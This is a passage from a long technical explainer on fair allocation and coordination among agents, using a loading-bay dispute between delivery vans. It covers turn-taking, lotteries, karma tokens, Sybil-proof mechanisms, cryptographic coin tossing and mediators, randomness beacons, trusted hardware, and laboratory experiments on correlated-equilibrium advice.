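Lau and Mui study agents that can neither talk nor share a coin. Both agents randomise until one insists and the other yields, then they swap roles every round. The analysis requires the two prizes together to exceed what the agents would get by making the same move, so it applies to the bay only if both vans get nothing when both wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, each van initially insists with probability 0.57 under their formulas. The vans take about two rounds to start alternating, and each has an expected payoff of 54.3. Using a shared coin to decide the first turn raises that to 60.

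If two vans that both yield can split the hour and get 7 each, alternating is still stable, but it averages only 6. They could do better by both yielding every round and making any van that insists go second from then on. Insisting would then earn 9 once and 3 in each later round, which is no better than 7 every round if the discount factor is at least 1/3.

Agents must be patient to keep taking turns when yielding to an agent that insists is worse than both insisting. In one of Lau and Mui's examples, each agent gets 2 if both insist and 2.3 if both yield. If only one insists, it gets 6 and the other loses 1. Taking turns gives each agent an average of 2.5 per round, but the agent whose turn it is to yield could insist instead. The harshest response would be for both to insist from then on. Under that response, the agent gets −1 + 6δ over two rounds if it keeps taking turns and 2 + 2δ if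 it stops, where δ is the discount factor. It therefore keeps taking turns only if δ is at least 3/4.

Turn-taking can also break down when agents can change partners. A van that has just had its good turn can expect 58.4 by staying, but 60 by finding a new partner and tossing again. If switching lowers its payoff by less than about 1.6, it will leave, and a coin toss every round replaces the rotation. *Repeated games with restarts* model this setting formally, and *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) gives an example in which partners begin to alternate only in the third round. Building trust slowly makes exploiting one partner after another less attractive.

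### More than two agents

With n agents, the simplest rotation is round-robin, in which each gets the good once every n rounds. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) points out that at the end of each cycle, no agent would prefer another's record to its own. The paper also warns against some common measures of fairness. One such measure divides the smallest number of wins by the largest, counting only agents that have won at least once, so it gives a perfect score of 1 when two agents alternate and a third never wins. Learning agents can score well on such measures while taking turns less reliably than agents that move at random.

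Round-robin ignores the possibility that agents want different things. Suppose three vans rank three slots as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van 1 | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 |
| Van 2 | 8:00 | 10:00 | 9:00 |
| Van 3 | 9:00 | 8:00 | 10:00 |

Under random serial dictatorship, the operator draws an order at random and each van in turn takes its favourite remaining slot. A van can never gain by misreporting its preferences, because its report affects only which slot it gets on its turn. The six possible orders produce only three different timetables.

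The probabilistic serial rule, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed in 2001, sets the odds differently. It treats each slot as a cake, and the vans all eat at the same speed, each from its favourite remaining cake. Vans 1 and 2 eat half of the 8:00 cake each, while van 3 eats half of the 9:00 cake. Vans 1 and 3 then split the rest of 9:00 while van 2 starts on 10:00, and all three finish 10:00 together. A van's probability of getting a slot is the share of that cake it ate. In this example, the operator can produce those probabilities by drawing from the same three timetables with different odds.

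| Slots for vans 1, 2 and 3 | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00, 10:00, 9:00 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9:00, 8:00, 10:00 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 10:00, 8:00, 9:00 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Under random serial dictatorship, van 1 avoids the 10:00 slot with probability 2/3 and van 3 with probability 5/6. If van 1 mainly wants to avoid 10:00, it will envy van 3's odds. The probabilistic serial rule gives both vans a probability of 3/4, but a van can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose van 3 values 9:00 at 10, 8:00 at 9 and 10:00 at 0. It gets an average value of 7.5 if it ranks the slots honestly and 8 if it pretends to prefer 8:00.

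*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) explains a theorem by Aanund Hylland that limits what any one-off rule can do. The theorem applies when there are at least three possible allocations and agents may value them in any way. If a rule makes honesty a dominant strategy and never misses a chance to help one agent without hurting the others, it must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule picks an agent at random, carries out that agent's favourite allocation, and picks further agents to break any ties. Intuitively, if a rule favours urgent agents, they will all report maximum urgency. The operator that sometimes gave the late slot to a third company avoided this result by giving up part of the vans' total and relying on what each agent believed about the other.

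### Unequal need

Broome's theory calls for weighted lotteries when claims differ in strength, giving the stronger claim a better chance. Brad Hooker objects that if one person needs a medicine to save a life and another needs it to save a finger, even a 1/1000 chance for the finger is too much. Piller answers that Broome also counts the unfairness of the final result. On this view, when claims are very unequal, giving the good directly to the stronger claimant is fairer than risking the wrong winner, so weighted lotteries are for claims that are nearly equal.

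With the values used earlier for early and late slots at the bay, the vans' payoffs total 14 if an urgent van goes before an ordinary one and 7 in the reverse order. A lottery that favors the urgent van four to one averages 12.6, which is 1.4 less than always letting the urgent van go first. Ordinary vans would again claim urgency too, so the weights don't help unless someone can verify the claims.

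The US lottery for H-1B work visas weights a worker's chances by the wage level of the job, which officials can check but which is a doubtful measure of need. According to JD Supra's *USCIS Implements Wage‑Level H‑1B Lottery*, a worker gets between one and four entries, depending on that level. National Law Review reports that the employer's later petition must match the wage level, occupation and location it registered.

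When disputes recur, another solution is to make agents ration their own claims. In a token scheme, often called karma, agents bid tokens that they can't buy with money. Under the two-agent rule in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019), the higher bidder goes first and gives the tokens it bid to the other agent, up to a cap on how many tokens an agent may hold. In an example from *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), a car with 9 tokens and an urgent trip bids 6 and beats a car that bids 2. When the first car's next trip is less urgent, it bids 1 and lets a car with an urgent trip go first.

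Rationing discourages false claims because each one spends tokens the van may need for an urgent load later. In the game with early and late slots, claiming urgency against an honest rival raises an urgent van's average payoff by 4 and an ordinary van's by only 0.5. A van with few tokens should therefore save them for urgent loads. The tokens have no other use, and *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) attributes their value to this need to ration them. Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium of a karma scheme maximises the product of the agents' long-run payoffs, which is larger when the total is higher and when it is split more evenly.

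Payments could also reveal how urgent each agent's need is, but they favour rich companies, and the public often resists them. Manhattan began charging drivers to enter its centre only in 2025, after proposals failed in 2008 and 2015. Tokens avoid that objection but have other weaknesses. An agent that is about to leave for good has no reason to save its tokens, so it will spend them on ordinary loads. An operator can also quietly issue extra tokens to a favourite.

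### Many copies of one agent

A lottery with equal odds for every entry is unfair if one company can enter many times. Suppose ten companies each enter one agent in a draw for the bay. If one company adds nine copies of its agent, its chance rises from 10% to 53%, and each rival's falls to 5%. If they all add nine copies, each company's chance is 10% again, but there are a hundred entries to process. Copies also give a company extra turns in a round-robin and extra places in the order for random serial dictatorship.

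The H-1B lottery shows how quickly multiple entries can grow. It used to select registrations rather than people, so someone with several registrations had several chances. *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026), from the US immigration agency USCIS, counts 28,125 eligible registrations in fiscal year 2021 for people who had more than one, about 10% of the total. By fiscal year 2024 there were 408,891, or 54%. Some people did have several job offers, but officials said they had evidence that several dozen small technology firms had colluded, according to Fragomen's *USCIS Received Record Number of Eligible Registrations*. The agency then gave each person one chance, however many employers had registered them. Multiple registrations fell to 47,314 in the first year of the new system and 7,828 in the second, Faegre Drinker (2025) reports. This remedy relies on passports and other identity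 documents, and software agents have no equivalent unless someone ties each one to its owner.

Entry payments can't make the lottery work without reliable identities either. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) studies rules for allocating a single good when agents have private values and can create false identities, known as Sybils. It requires that the rule always allocates the good, treats agents alike, makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, charges nothing to agents with no use for the good, and never rewards creating a false identity. The only rule that meets these requirements is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

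The proof starts with one agent that values the good at u and a crowd of rivals that value it at a lower amount, v. If the rivals have some chance of winning, the first agent can enter a copy that bids v and take a share of that chance at a low price. With n agents, the copy is worth about (u − v)/n times the rivals' total chance. To deter copying, the first agent's payoff must drop by at least that much whenever another rival joins. Because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit and a payoff can't keep falling forever, the agent with the highest value must win almost every time in a large crowd. Further steps extend this result to small groups.

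Relaxing the requirements makes lotteries possible again. If bidders only have to gain nothing from submitting copies when everyone else is honest, the operator can hold a draw among all bidders above a threshold, or an auction if no one bids above it. The operator could also leave the good unused more often as the number of entries grows. If each entry halves the chance that anyone gets the bay, submitting copies never helps, but with two vans the bay would be empty three quarters of the time.

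Token schemes reward copies too, if every new identity receives a starting grant or a share of the tokens that others pay. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, find that even without such grants, copies help when agents earn tokens by working, because an agent with more identities gets more of the jobs. By their formula, an agent that stops working once it holds five tokens, and has half as many chances to earn a token as to spend one, can pay for 49% of the services it wants. One copy doubles its chances to earn and raises that to 83%, and a second copy raises it to 95%. Since the benefit shrinks quickly, a modest fee for each identity may deter most agents. But the designer has to charge it early, because agents without copies earn less as copies spread, which gives them more reason to create their own.

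Entry fees and identity checks do little to stop a lottery's operator from entering copies of its own agent, because the operator collects the fees and decides which identities are real. Even an honest draw favours the company with ten of the nineteen entries. To detect this, the other companies need to inspect the list of entrants as well as the draw, and to know who owns each agent on the list.

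## Theory and engineering: replacing the trusted operator with a protocol

Two van companies that distrust every operator can toss the coin themselves by exchanging messages. If each announced a random bit, whichever agent spoke second could choose its bit to win. Manuel Blum solved this in 1981 with a protocol for tossing a coin by telephone. A common modern version uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string, or to recover an input from its string if the input is too long to guess.

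1. The first agent picks a random bit a and a long random number, called a nonce. It sends the second agent the hash of the two together.
2. The second agent picks a random bit b and sends it openly.
3. The first agent reveals a and the nonce.
4. The second agent hashes them and checks that the result matches the string from step 1. If a and b are equal, the first van unloads first. Otherwise the second van does.

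Without the nonce, the second agent could hash 0 and 1, see which one matched, and choose b accordingly. The hash also stops the first agent from changing a once it has seen b. The toss is fair if either agent picks its bit at random, so each company has to trust only the hash function and its own software.

### Quitting after a bad result

The first agent knows the result as soon as it receives b, while the second is still waiting. If the first agent has lost, it can stop replying and blame the network. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, note that Blum's protocol gives an honest agent an unbiased result only if the other agent doesn't quit early. If the companies toss again after a failure, an agent that can quit once after losing wins 75% of the time, and an agent that can keep quitting always wins.

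At the loading bay, the companies could agree that an agent loses the toss if it fails to reveal its bit, so quitting never helps. But an agent with a bad connection will lose tosses it would otherwise have won, and a rival that can jam its connection will win every time.

It would be better if the honest agent still got a fair coin when the other one quit. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors are Faulty*, proved that no two-agent protocol can fully achieve this. If the protocol has r rounds of messages and honest agents always end up with the same result, one of the agents can shift the other's odds by at least

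1/(8r + 2).

With ten rounds, this is 1/82, so a cheat can win at least 51.2% of the time.

Cleve's proof uses each agent's fallback, the result it would adopt if the other quit at that moment. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so if they are fair they match half the time. By the end they always match, so at some point one agent's fallback must be more likely to match the other's next fallback than the other's current one. An agent that wants heads can exploit this by sending one more message before quitting if its own fallback is heads, and quitting at once if it is tails. There are 4r + 1 such strategies, and Cleve shows that their average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of them has a bias that large. Stronger encryption doesn't prevent this, because the cheat needs only the honest program and the ability to stop it.

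Moran and colleagues came close to this limit with a protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant. In each round, both agents learn a bit. The bits are meaningless before a secret, randomly chosen round, and from that round on they all equal the real result. Quitting before the secret round gains nothing and quitting after it is too late to change the result, so a cheating agent has to guess the exact round.

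A small bias hardly matters for the two vans. Winning is worth 6 more than losing, so a bias of 1/82 raises the cheat's average payoff by 0.07. Repeating Blum's toss and taking the majority is simpler, but its bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√r.

### Deposits

Draws with more agents have the same weakness, and making any agent that stays silent lose no longer fixes it. Suppose ten agents commit to random numbers, reveal them, and use the sum to pick a winner. One company secretly runs two of the agents and waits until last to reveal one of its numbers. If revealing it would make neither of its agents win, the company withholds it. The others exclude the silent agent and draw again among nine, which gives the company's other agent a second chance. The company's chance of winning rises from 20% to 29%.

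A deposit that the agent loses by staying silent can make this unprofitable. Revealing its number means giving up one chance in nine of winning the prize, so the agent should reveal it if the deposit is worth more than a ninth of the prize. In the two-van toss with a repeat after each failure, quitting raises the loser's expected payoff from 3 to 6, so the deposit has to exceed 3.

One option for holding the agents' deposits is a smart contract, a program with public code that a blockchain's computers run jointly. The agents then have to trust the blockchain to record their messages before the deadline, since an agent whose message arrives late loses its deposit.

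Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, use deposits to make agents follow the draw as well as complete it. Both agents pay in, and the contract publicly draws a joint move. After playing, each agent tells the contract whether the other complied, and the contract destroys the deposit of any agent reported for not complying. At the bay, the contract could tell both vans to yield and take a deposit of 3 from each. A van that insisted would get 9 and lose 3, leaving it with 6, which is less than the 7 it gets by yielding. The payoff of 7 each is more than private recommendations can achieve. The same method works in the prisoner's dilemma, where a deposit of 2 is enough to deter defection.

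The contract's only information about what happened at the bay comes from the agents' reports. An agent's report affects only the other's deposit, so the agent receives the same amount whether or not it reports honestly. It could therefore threaten to file a false report unless the other pays. Hubáček and Yeo find that their scheme is safe from such extortion if every outcome in the draw pays both agents equally, and if the agents have no other funds and can go to court. An ordinary coin toss for the bay doesn't meet the equal-payment condition, because it pays one van 9 and the other 3.

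### Why two agents can't talk their way to private advice

A recommending mediator is harder to replace than a coin because it has to keep each agent's advice secret from the other. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, cite a result by Imre Bárány that two agents who only talk before playing can never do better than a mixture of Nash equilibria. When they finish talking, both have the same record of messages. Each may also have made private random choices, but the other knows only what the record reveals about them. So, given the record, their moves are independent, and each must be a best response to the other. In the loading-bay game, this means the two vans can't both average more than 6, the same limit as with a public coin.

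Dodis and colleagues get around this by assuming that the agents can't break strong encryption, so an agent can handle a message that it can't read. Suppose the vans want the device that draws DC, CD and CC with equal odds, where D means insist and C means yield. The first agent shuffles the three pairs, encrypts both moves in each pair, and sends them to the second agent. The second agent picks a pair at random, scrambles the encryption of the first agent's move without changing the move inside, and sends it back. The first agent decrypts it and learns its own move, but can't tell which pair it came from. It then reveals the second agent's moves from all three pairs in their shuffled order, and the second agent reads the one from the pair it picked.

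If the second agent reads C, its pair could be DC or CC, and the shuffle hides which, so it learns exactly as much as it would have from a mediator. To rule out cheating, the first agent proves that its encrypted list contains the agreed pairs, and the second proves that it sent back an entry from that list. These proofs don't reveal the order of the list or the second agent's choice. The exchange takes five messages, and the work grows with the length of the list. The best device for the bay, with probabilities of 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, needs a list of seven pairs.

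The first agent learns its move before the second does, so it could quit at that point. If it quits, the vans still have to play the game, and the second agent can punish it by insisting, which leaves it with at most 3. If it continues, it expects 5 after drawing C and 9 after drawing D, so it has no reason to quit. Dodis and colleagues show that this holds in general, because following a correlated equilibrium never gives an agent less than the lowest payoff that the other could force on it.

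The threat is credible at the bay because a van that expects its rival to insist will yield. In other games, punishing a cheat may also hurt the punisher, who might not follow through, so the threat may be empty. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-agent games, every cryptographic replacement for the mediator relies on empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* offers a variant of the encrypted draw that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria.

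*Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues, 2025) carries out private draws on a blockchain. In one version, the first agent gets a secret random number from a separate contract, and that number determines its move. The second agent then gets its move through oblivious transfer, which lets it read one entry from a list without revealing which one. The agents no longer need a mediator, but they must trust the source of the secret number.

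None of these private draws can replace a delegated mediator, because each agent can still ignore the advice it receives. In the prisoner's dilemma, something such as the deposits above has to bind the agents' moves.

### More agents, less cryptography

With enough agents, private messages can replace encryption. In 2006 Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern worked out how many agents this takes when up to k of them may collude for gain and up to t more may behave arbitrarily, through malice or a software fault. If there are more than 3k + 3t agents, they can reproduce any mediator whose equilibrium withstands that many of each kind. For example, if two delivery vans might collude and one might malfunction, the group needs at least ten vans.

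The usual method is secret sharing. An agent hides a number by drawing a random curve that passes through it and giving each of the others one point on the curve. With a suitable type of curve, any three points reveal nothing about the number and any four determine it. The agents can run the mediator's program by doing arithmetic on their points, without seeing the hidden numbers. At the end, each agent sends its point for a van's recommendation to that van alone. Ten agents hold enough points to detect and correct three false ones.

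*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proved that this threshold is exact, since nine agents can't reproduce every mediator without further help. Fewer agents are enough if they know each other's payoffs and can punish cheats by leaving everyone worse off. Cryptography reduces the number further if the agents accept a tiny chance of failure and have a public-key infrastructure, a trusted directory that links each agent to its encryption key.

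| Message delivery | What the agents have | Condition | Smallest group for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Private channels only | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| On time | Known payoffs and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| On time | Cryptography and a key directory, small error | n > k + t | 4 |
| Any delay | Private channels only | n > 4k + 4t | 13 |
| Any delay | Private channels, small error | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |

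The last two rows come from *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018). Delays make the problem harder because nobody can tell a slow agent from one that has deliberately stopped replying. A group of 13 that might include three bad agents must be ready to proceed after hearing from ten. The missing three may all be honest, which would leave all three bad agents among the ten, so those ten must meet the ordinary threshold on their own. Geffner and Halpern (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that the figure of 4k + 4t is also exact.

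The exchange may also stall forever, so the agents need to know what happens if it does. The game can impose a default move, or each agent can leave instructions in advance. A van's instructions, for example, might be to insist if the talks never finish. If such instructions can punish whoever caused the delay, n > 3k + 4t is enough, or 11 agents in the example.

All these figures depend on knowing who controls each agent. A company that secretly runs four of the ten agents can break the guarantee, and software is easy to copy. Two vans alone at a bay would also have to recruit helpers, who would together act as the operator. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025), for example, divides the work among five agents. Three split up and encrypt the joint plan, and the other two shuffle the pieces and deliver them.

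Abraham, Dolev and Halpern concede that their protocols move trust from the operator to other parts of the system. The agents have to trust that nobody can intercept their private messages, and in the smallest groups they also depend on the key directory. Even so, a few helpers chosen by both companies seem easier to accept than a single operator chosen by one of them, because a single dishonest operator can rig the draw.

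### Public randomness

For a public coin, the vans can use a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US standards agency NIST runs one that publishes 512 signed random bits every minute, and Hubáček and Yeo suggest it as a source of randomness for their contract. The companies could agree at 7:30 that the first van will unload first if the last bit published at 8:00 is 0. They have to agree before the number is published, and both should keep a signed copy of the agreement.

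With the NIST beacon, agents have to trust a single agency. Its staff could see a number early and tell one of the companies, which could then propose terms that suit it. Drand spreads this trust over a group of independent organisations, each with a share of a signing key. When enough of them sign the current round's number, their signatures combine into one, and its hash is the random value. Each round has only one valid combined signature, so the last organisation to sign can't change the result by choosing what to contribute. If too many refuse to sign, the beacon stops. If enough of them collude, they can compute future values, but they still can't choose them.

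Blockchains also produce random values, but some of them let the last contributor influence the result. On Ethereum, the computers that propose blocks each add a contribution they can't choose freely, but the last one can skip its turn, which leaves a different value. If one bit of that value decides who gets the bay, a company that controls the last turn can win 75% of the time. If it controls the last two turns, it can choose among four values and win 94% of the time. Skipping a turn forfeits the reward for that block, so this source may be good enough for a parking space but not for a large contract. A designer can make this manipulation harder by passing the value through a calculation too slow for the last contributor to finish before its deadline, though the agents then have to trust that nobody has a much faster computer.

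*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever decides the order of transactions can also profit by acting on what the transactions reveal. A contract that collects the agents' moves or bids should therefore keep them encrypted until everyone has committed.

### A mediator inside sealed hardware

Some disputes require judgment. A mediator might have to compare a driver's message about thawing fish with a delivery schedule. A language model can do this, but running a large one through secret sharing or encryption is very slow. Even proving that a model ran correctly, without hiding anything, was slow when Sun and colleagues wrote. They reported that it made each run 10 to 20 times slower for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

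A trusted execution environment is much faster. It is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The companies first agree on the mediator's code, instructions and model weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), and compute a hash of all this as a fingerprint. The operator then loads the mediator, and the processor signs a statement, called an attestation, with the fingerprint of what it loaded. The statement also includes a fresh number from the agents, which shows that it is new, and an encryption key created inside the protected area. Each agent checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and uses the key to encrypt its report.

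If the hardware works, attestation proves that the agreed program is running and that only this program can read the reports. This deals with several problems from earlier sections, because the operator can't leak one side's advice to the other, secretly change the odds, or stop the mediator from ending talks when its rule requires it. The mediator can also act as a delegated mediator if it holds the only key that can book the slot. An agent that gives the mediator a copy of its key and keeps the original can still make a different move.

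The operator still controls the power supply and the network connection, so it could run the mediator repeatedly on the same reports and release only the ruling it liked. This is another version of quitting after a bad toss. To prevent it, the program can take its randomness from a beacon value published after the reports arrive, and the companies can accept only the first ruling entered in a public log.

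Matching fingerprints prove that both companies face the same model, but attestation doesn't show that the model judges well or that the reports are true. Language models make systematic errors as judges, and the model may misread a claim or favour one style of writing. It might even contain a hidden preference from its training.

Publishing the model also lets a company test a thousand versions of its claim in private and submit the one that wins most often. If the weights stay secret, only the developer can do this, but outsiders can't examine the model for bias. It is probably safer to give the model a narrow task, such as extracting the delivery deadline from a message, and let a short program that both companies can read decide who goes first.

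The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025 several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection by using inexpensive equipment on its memory connections. In some cases they extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker produce a valid attestation for a program that was not running in a protected area. Chip makers generally consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products' protection. In 2026 researchers reported a processor flaw that let software on the host machine interfere with a protected program. Makers can often fix such flaws with updates, and an agent can refuse attestations from machines that haven't installed them.

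Physical attacks matter most when the operator has a stake in the dispute, because the server is in its own building. Two rival companies should therefore not run the mediator on a machine that either of them owns. They could place it in a data centre that neither controls, or run copies on chips from two manufacturers and accept a ruling only if both copies agree. They would still have to trust the manufacturers' signing keys and the people with access to the machines, but with two copies, a cheat would have to compromise both to forge a ruling.

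## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have tested whether real players expect each other to follow a device's advice, which the theory doesn't settle. In these experiments, people play a game with money at stake, and a computer sends each player private advice.

### Advice in Chicken

*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) used a version of Chicken with larger payoffs than the loading bay's. Two players who both insist get 3 each, and two who both yield get 39 each. If only one insists, that player gets 48 and the other gets 9. With probability 0.375 the device advised the first player to insist and the second to yield, with probability 0.375 it advised the reverse, and with probability 0.25 it advised both to yield. Players who followed the advice would average 31.125 each. Duffy and Feltovich, who describe the experiment, give the mixed equilibrium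 payoff as 20.4, although the payoffs they print give 21.

People followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned well over the mixed-equilibrium payoff but less than 31.125. Compliance rose when Cason and Sharma replaced the human opponent with a program that always obeyed, and it stayed high when another person received the program's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that people had disobeyed because they doubted their opponents would obey, and that concern about how the money was shared mattered little. With the printed payoffs, a player who hears "yield" averages 21 from either move, so even a slight suspicion that the opponent will back down after hearing "insist" is a reason to disobey.

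Duffy and Feltovich compared four devices using the loading bay's payoffs. Each of their 192 participants played 20 rounds with advice and 20 without, against changing opponents. The instructions gave the device's odds but did not suggest that following its advice would benefit players. Two of the devices were the equal-thirds draw and the coin from the theory above. The third had a 20% chance of advising both players to insist and an 80% chance of advising only one to, but following it was still a correlated equilibrium. The fourth had an 80% chance of advising both to yield, which was too high for following it to be an equilibrium.

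| Device | Average payoff if both obey | Advice that people followed | Matches expected if they ignored it | Average payoff they earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Coin | 6 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Crash-prone | 4.8 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
| Too generous | 6.8 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |
| No device | – | – | – | 5.39 |

The fourth column matters because players who ignore the advice and randomise as in the mixed equilibrium will still match the advice about half the time. By that standard, people paid real attention only to equal thirds and the coin. They recognised that they could do better by disobeying the generous device. A player it tells to yield averages 6.6 by obeying and 8 by insisting, if the opponent obeys. In the last five rounds, people followed only 51% of its advice.

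Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow a device if it is a correlated equilibrium and pays more than the Nash equilibria they could otherwise expect. The crash-prone device failed the second test, but it also requires players to obey much more reliably. Insisting is worthwhile only if the opponent insists no more than 40% of the time. Under equal thirds or the coin, a player who hears "insist" knows that the opponent heard "yield", so obeying is worthwhile if the opponent is at least 60% reliable. Under the crash-prone device, the opponent also heard "insist" in a third of such cases, which raises the required reliability to 80%. Actual compliance was 54%, so people may have given up on the device because they couldn't rely on each other, regardless of its payoffs. An operator can calculate the required reliability before launching a device.

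The better devices changed behaviour more than they changed earnings. Players crashed in 15.9% of rounds without advice, compared with 14.0% under equal thirds and 11.3% under the coin. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between the devices, but each had only four sessions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

### Where trust in the other player comes from

A later, larger experiment did not reproduce the effect of an obedient opponent. In *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination* (Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa, 2025), 838 people each made one decision online in a similar game. About 74% followed the advice, and it made no difference whether they faced a person or a program that always obeyed. Sharing a taste in painters with the opponent, which the experimenters used to create a sense of group membership, also made no difference.

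The content of the advice mattered more. People followed advice to yield about 20 percentage points more often than advice to insist. Players told to insist against the obedient program could be certain that it would yield, so they would get 50 points by insisting and 40 by yielding, but only about half insisted. The difference was worth 33 cents, and Aldama and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have understood or believed the description of the program. Participants also had no second round to apply what they had learned. A guarantee about the other side seems to help only if players understand and believe it.

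In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022), drivers received private route recommendations from a correlation device, along with a rating of the device based on earlier participants' experience. The experimenters' travel-time forecasts assumed that more of the other drivers would comply when the rating was higher. Participants followed the advice more often when the rating was high, and in the long run their choices were close to the device's recommendations.

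People can also correlate their moves by talking, sometimes at a third party's expense. Duffy and Feltovich describe a 1998 experiment by Diego Moreno and John Wooders in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two get 1 each and the third loses 2. Otherwise, the first two lose 1 each and the third gets 2. If all three randomise separately, the first two lose 0.5 each on average. If the first two secretly agree to follow the same coin toss, all three players break even on average. When Moreno and Wooders let people send private messages before playing, the first two players' moves became highly correlated.

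### Public and private advice

In the loading-bay game, players who follow equal thirds earn more on average than players who follow a coin, so comparing the two devices there mixes the effect of privacy with the effect of higher pay. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects by using payoffs that give obedient players an average of 14 under either device. Both players get 2 if both insist and 14 if both yield. If only one insists, that player gets 17 and the other gets 11.

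The 96 participants followed the coin 78% of the time and the equal-thirds device 72% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearest for advice to yield, which people followed 88% of the time with the coin and 75% with equal thirds. A player who defies that advice can expect to crash and lose 9 under the coin, but loses only 3 on average under equal thirds. Compliance with the coin also rose from 76% in the first half of the experiment to 81% in the second, while compliance with equal thirds fell from 74% to 69%.

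In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment too, players earned slightly more with the coin than with equal thirds, although the coin's predicted payoff was lower. Neither experiment shows that the coin is better, but private advice has not yet produced the 6% advantage over the coin that theory predicts for the loading bay. An operator that serves people would have to keep its advice secret for a gain that may not appear.

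### When the loser gets much less

In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) tested how readily the loser of a fair draw accepts the smaller prize. Their 288 participants in Istanbul played six versions of Battle of the Sexes, a game much like the dispute at the bay when two waiting vans get nothing. Neither player gets anything unless one goes for the larger prize and the other for the smaller. A computer picked who should get the larger prize, with equal odds, and advised both players accordingly.

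| Prizes, in Turkish lira | Players who accepted the smaller prize when advised to | Players who took the larger prize when advised to |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 1 | 41% | 92% |
| 10 and 1 | 47% | 87% |
| 7 and 1 | 58% | 91% |
| 10 and 4 | 67% | 94% |
| 13 and 7 | 79% | 87% |
| 10 and 7 | 84% | 92% |

Losers rebelled more often when the gap between the prizes was wide and when they had little to lose. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes so strong that some people would rather both players got nothing. But in two of the games, greed could explain it equally well. With prizes of 10 and 1 lira, the winner failed to claim the larger prize 13% of the time. A loser who tried for the larger prize would therefore average 1.3 lira, compared with 0.87 for accepting the smaller one.

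Results from a later stage of the experiment, in which one player in each pair could choose whether to request advice, make the greed explanation less convincing. In that stage, winners in the same game claimed the larger prize 98% of the time, so a loser who tried for it would have earned only 0.18 lira on average. Half of the losers still refused the 1 lira.

The loading bay's prizes of 9 and 3 are closest to those in the game with prizes of 10 and 4, where a third of the losers refused. If human drivers behaved the same way, a coin toss would often end in a crash or a standoff. Alternation might be safer because each loser could expect the next good turn. Unequal prizes didn't discourage people from asking for advice, which they did 78% of the time, with no systematic difference between the games.

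### Committing to a device in advance

Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, tested whether people would commit to a device before its draw. They used the game by Moulin and Vial described earlier, with the 7s replaced by 5s. Its only Nash equilibrium gives each player 3. The device drew payoffs of 3 and 3, 5 and 2, or 2 and 5 with equal probability, so if both players committed, each would get 3⅓ on average.

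Both players committed in only 31 of 480 pairings (6.5%), and the rate fell as the rounds went on. Keeping the same partners throughout raised it only to 9%. Yet people did not object to the lottery itself. When Georgalos and colleagues offered it outside the game against a guaranteed payoff of 3, people chose it 71% of the time, and 66% of the time when the draw also set a partner's payoff.

A player who commits while the other plays the equilibrium move averages a payoff of 1⅔ instead of 3, which helps to explain the difference. Committing is worthwhile only if the other player commits with a probability of at least 2/3, and individuals did so just 22% of the time. Georgalos and colleagues therefore suggest that people chose the less risky equilibrium. Risk doesn't explain everything, because people were no more willing to commit in one variant with larger payoffs, where the required probability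 drops to 4/9.

A delegated mediator could remove most of this risk by playing the equilibrium move for anyone who delegated alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The low take-up therefore points to a problem with devices that leave a lone participant exposed, and doesn't show that people dislike handing over their moves.

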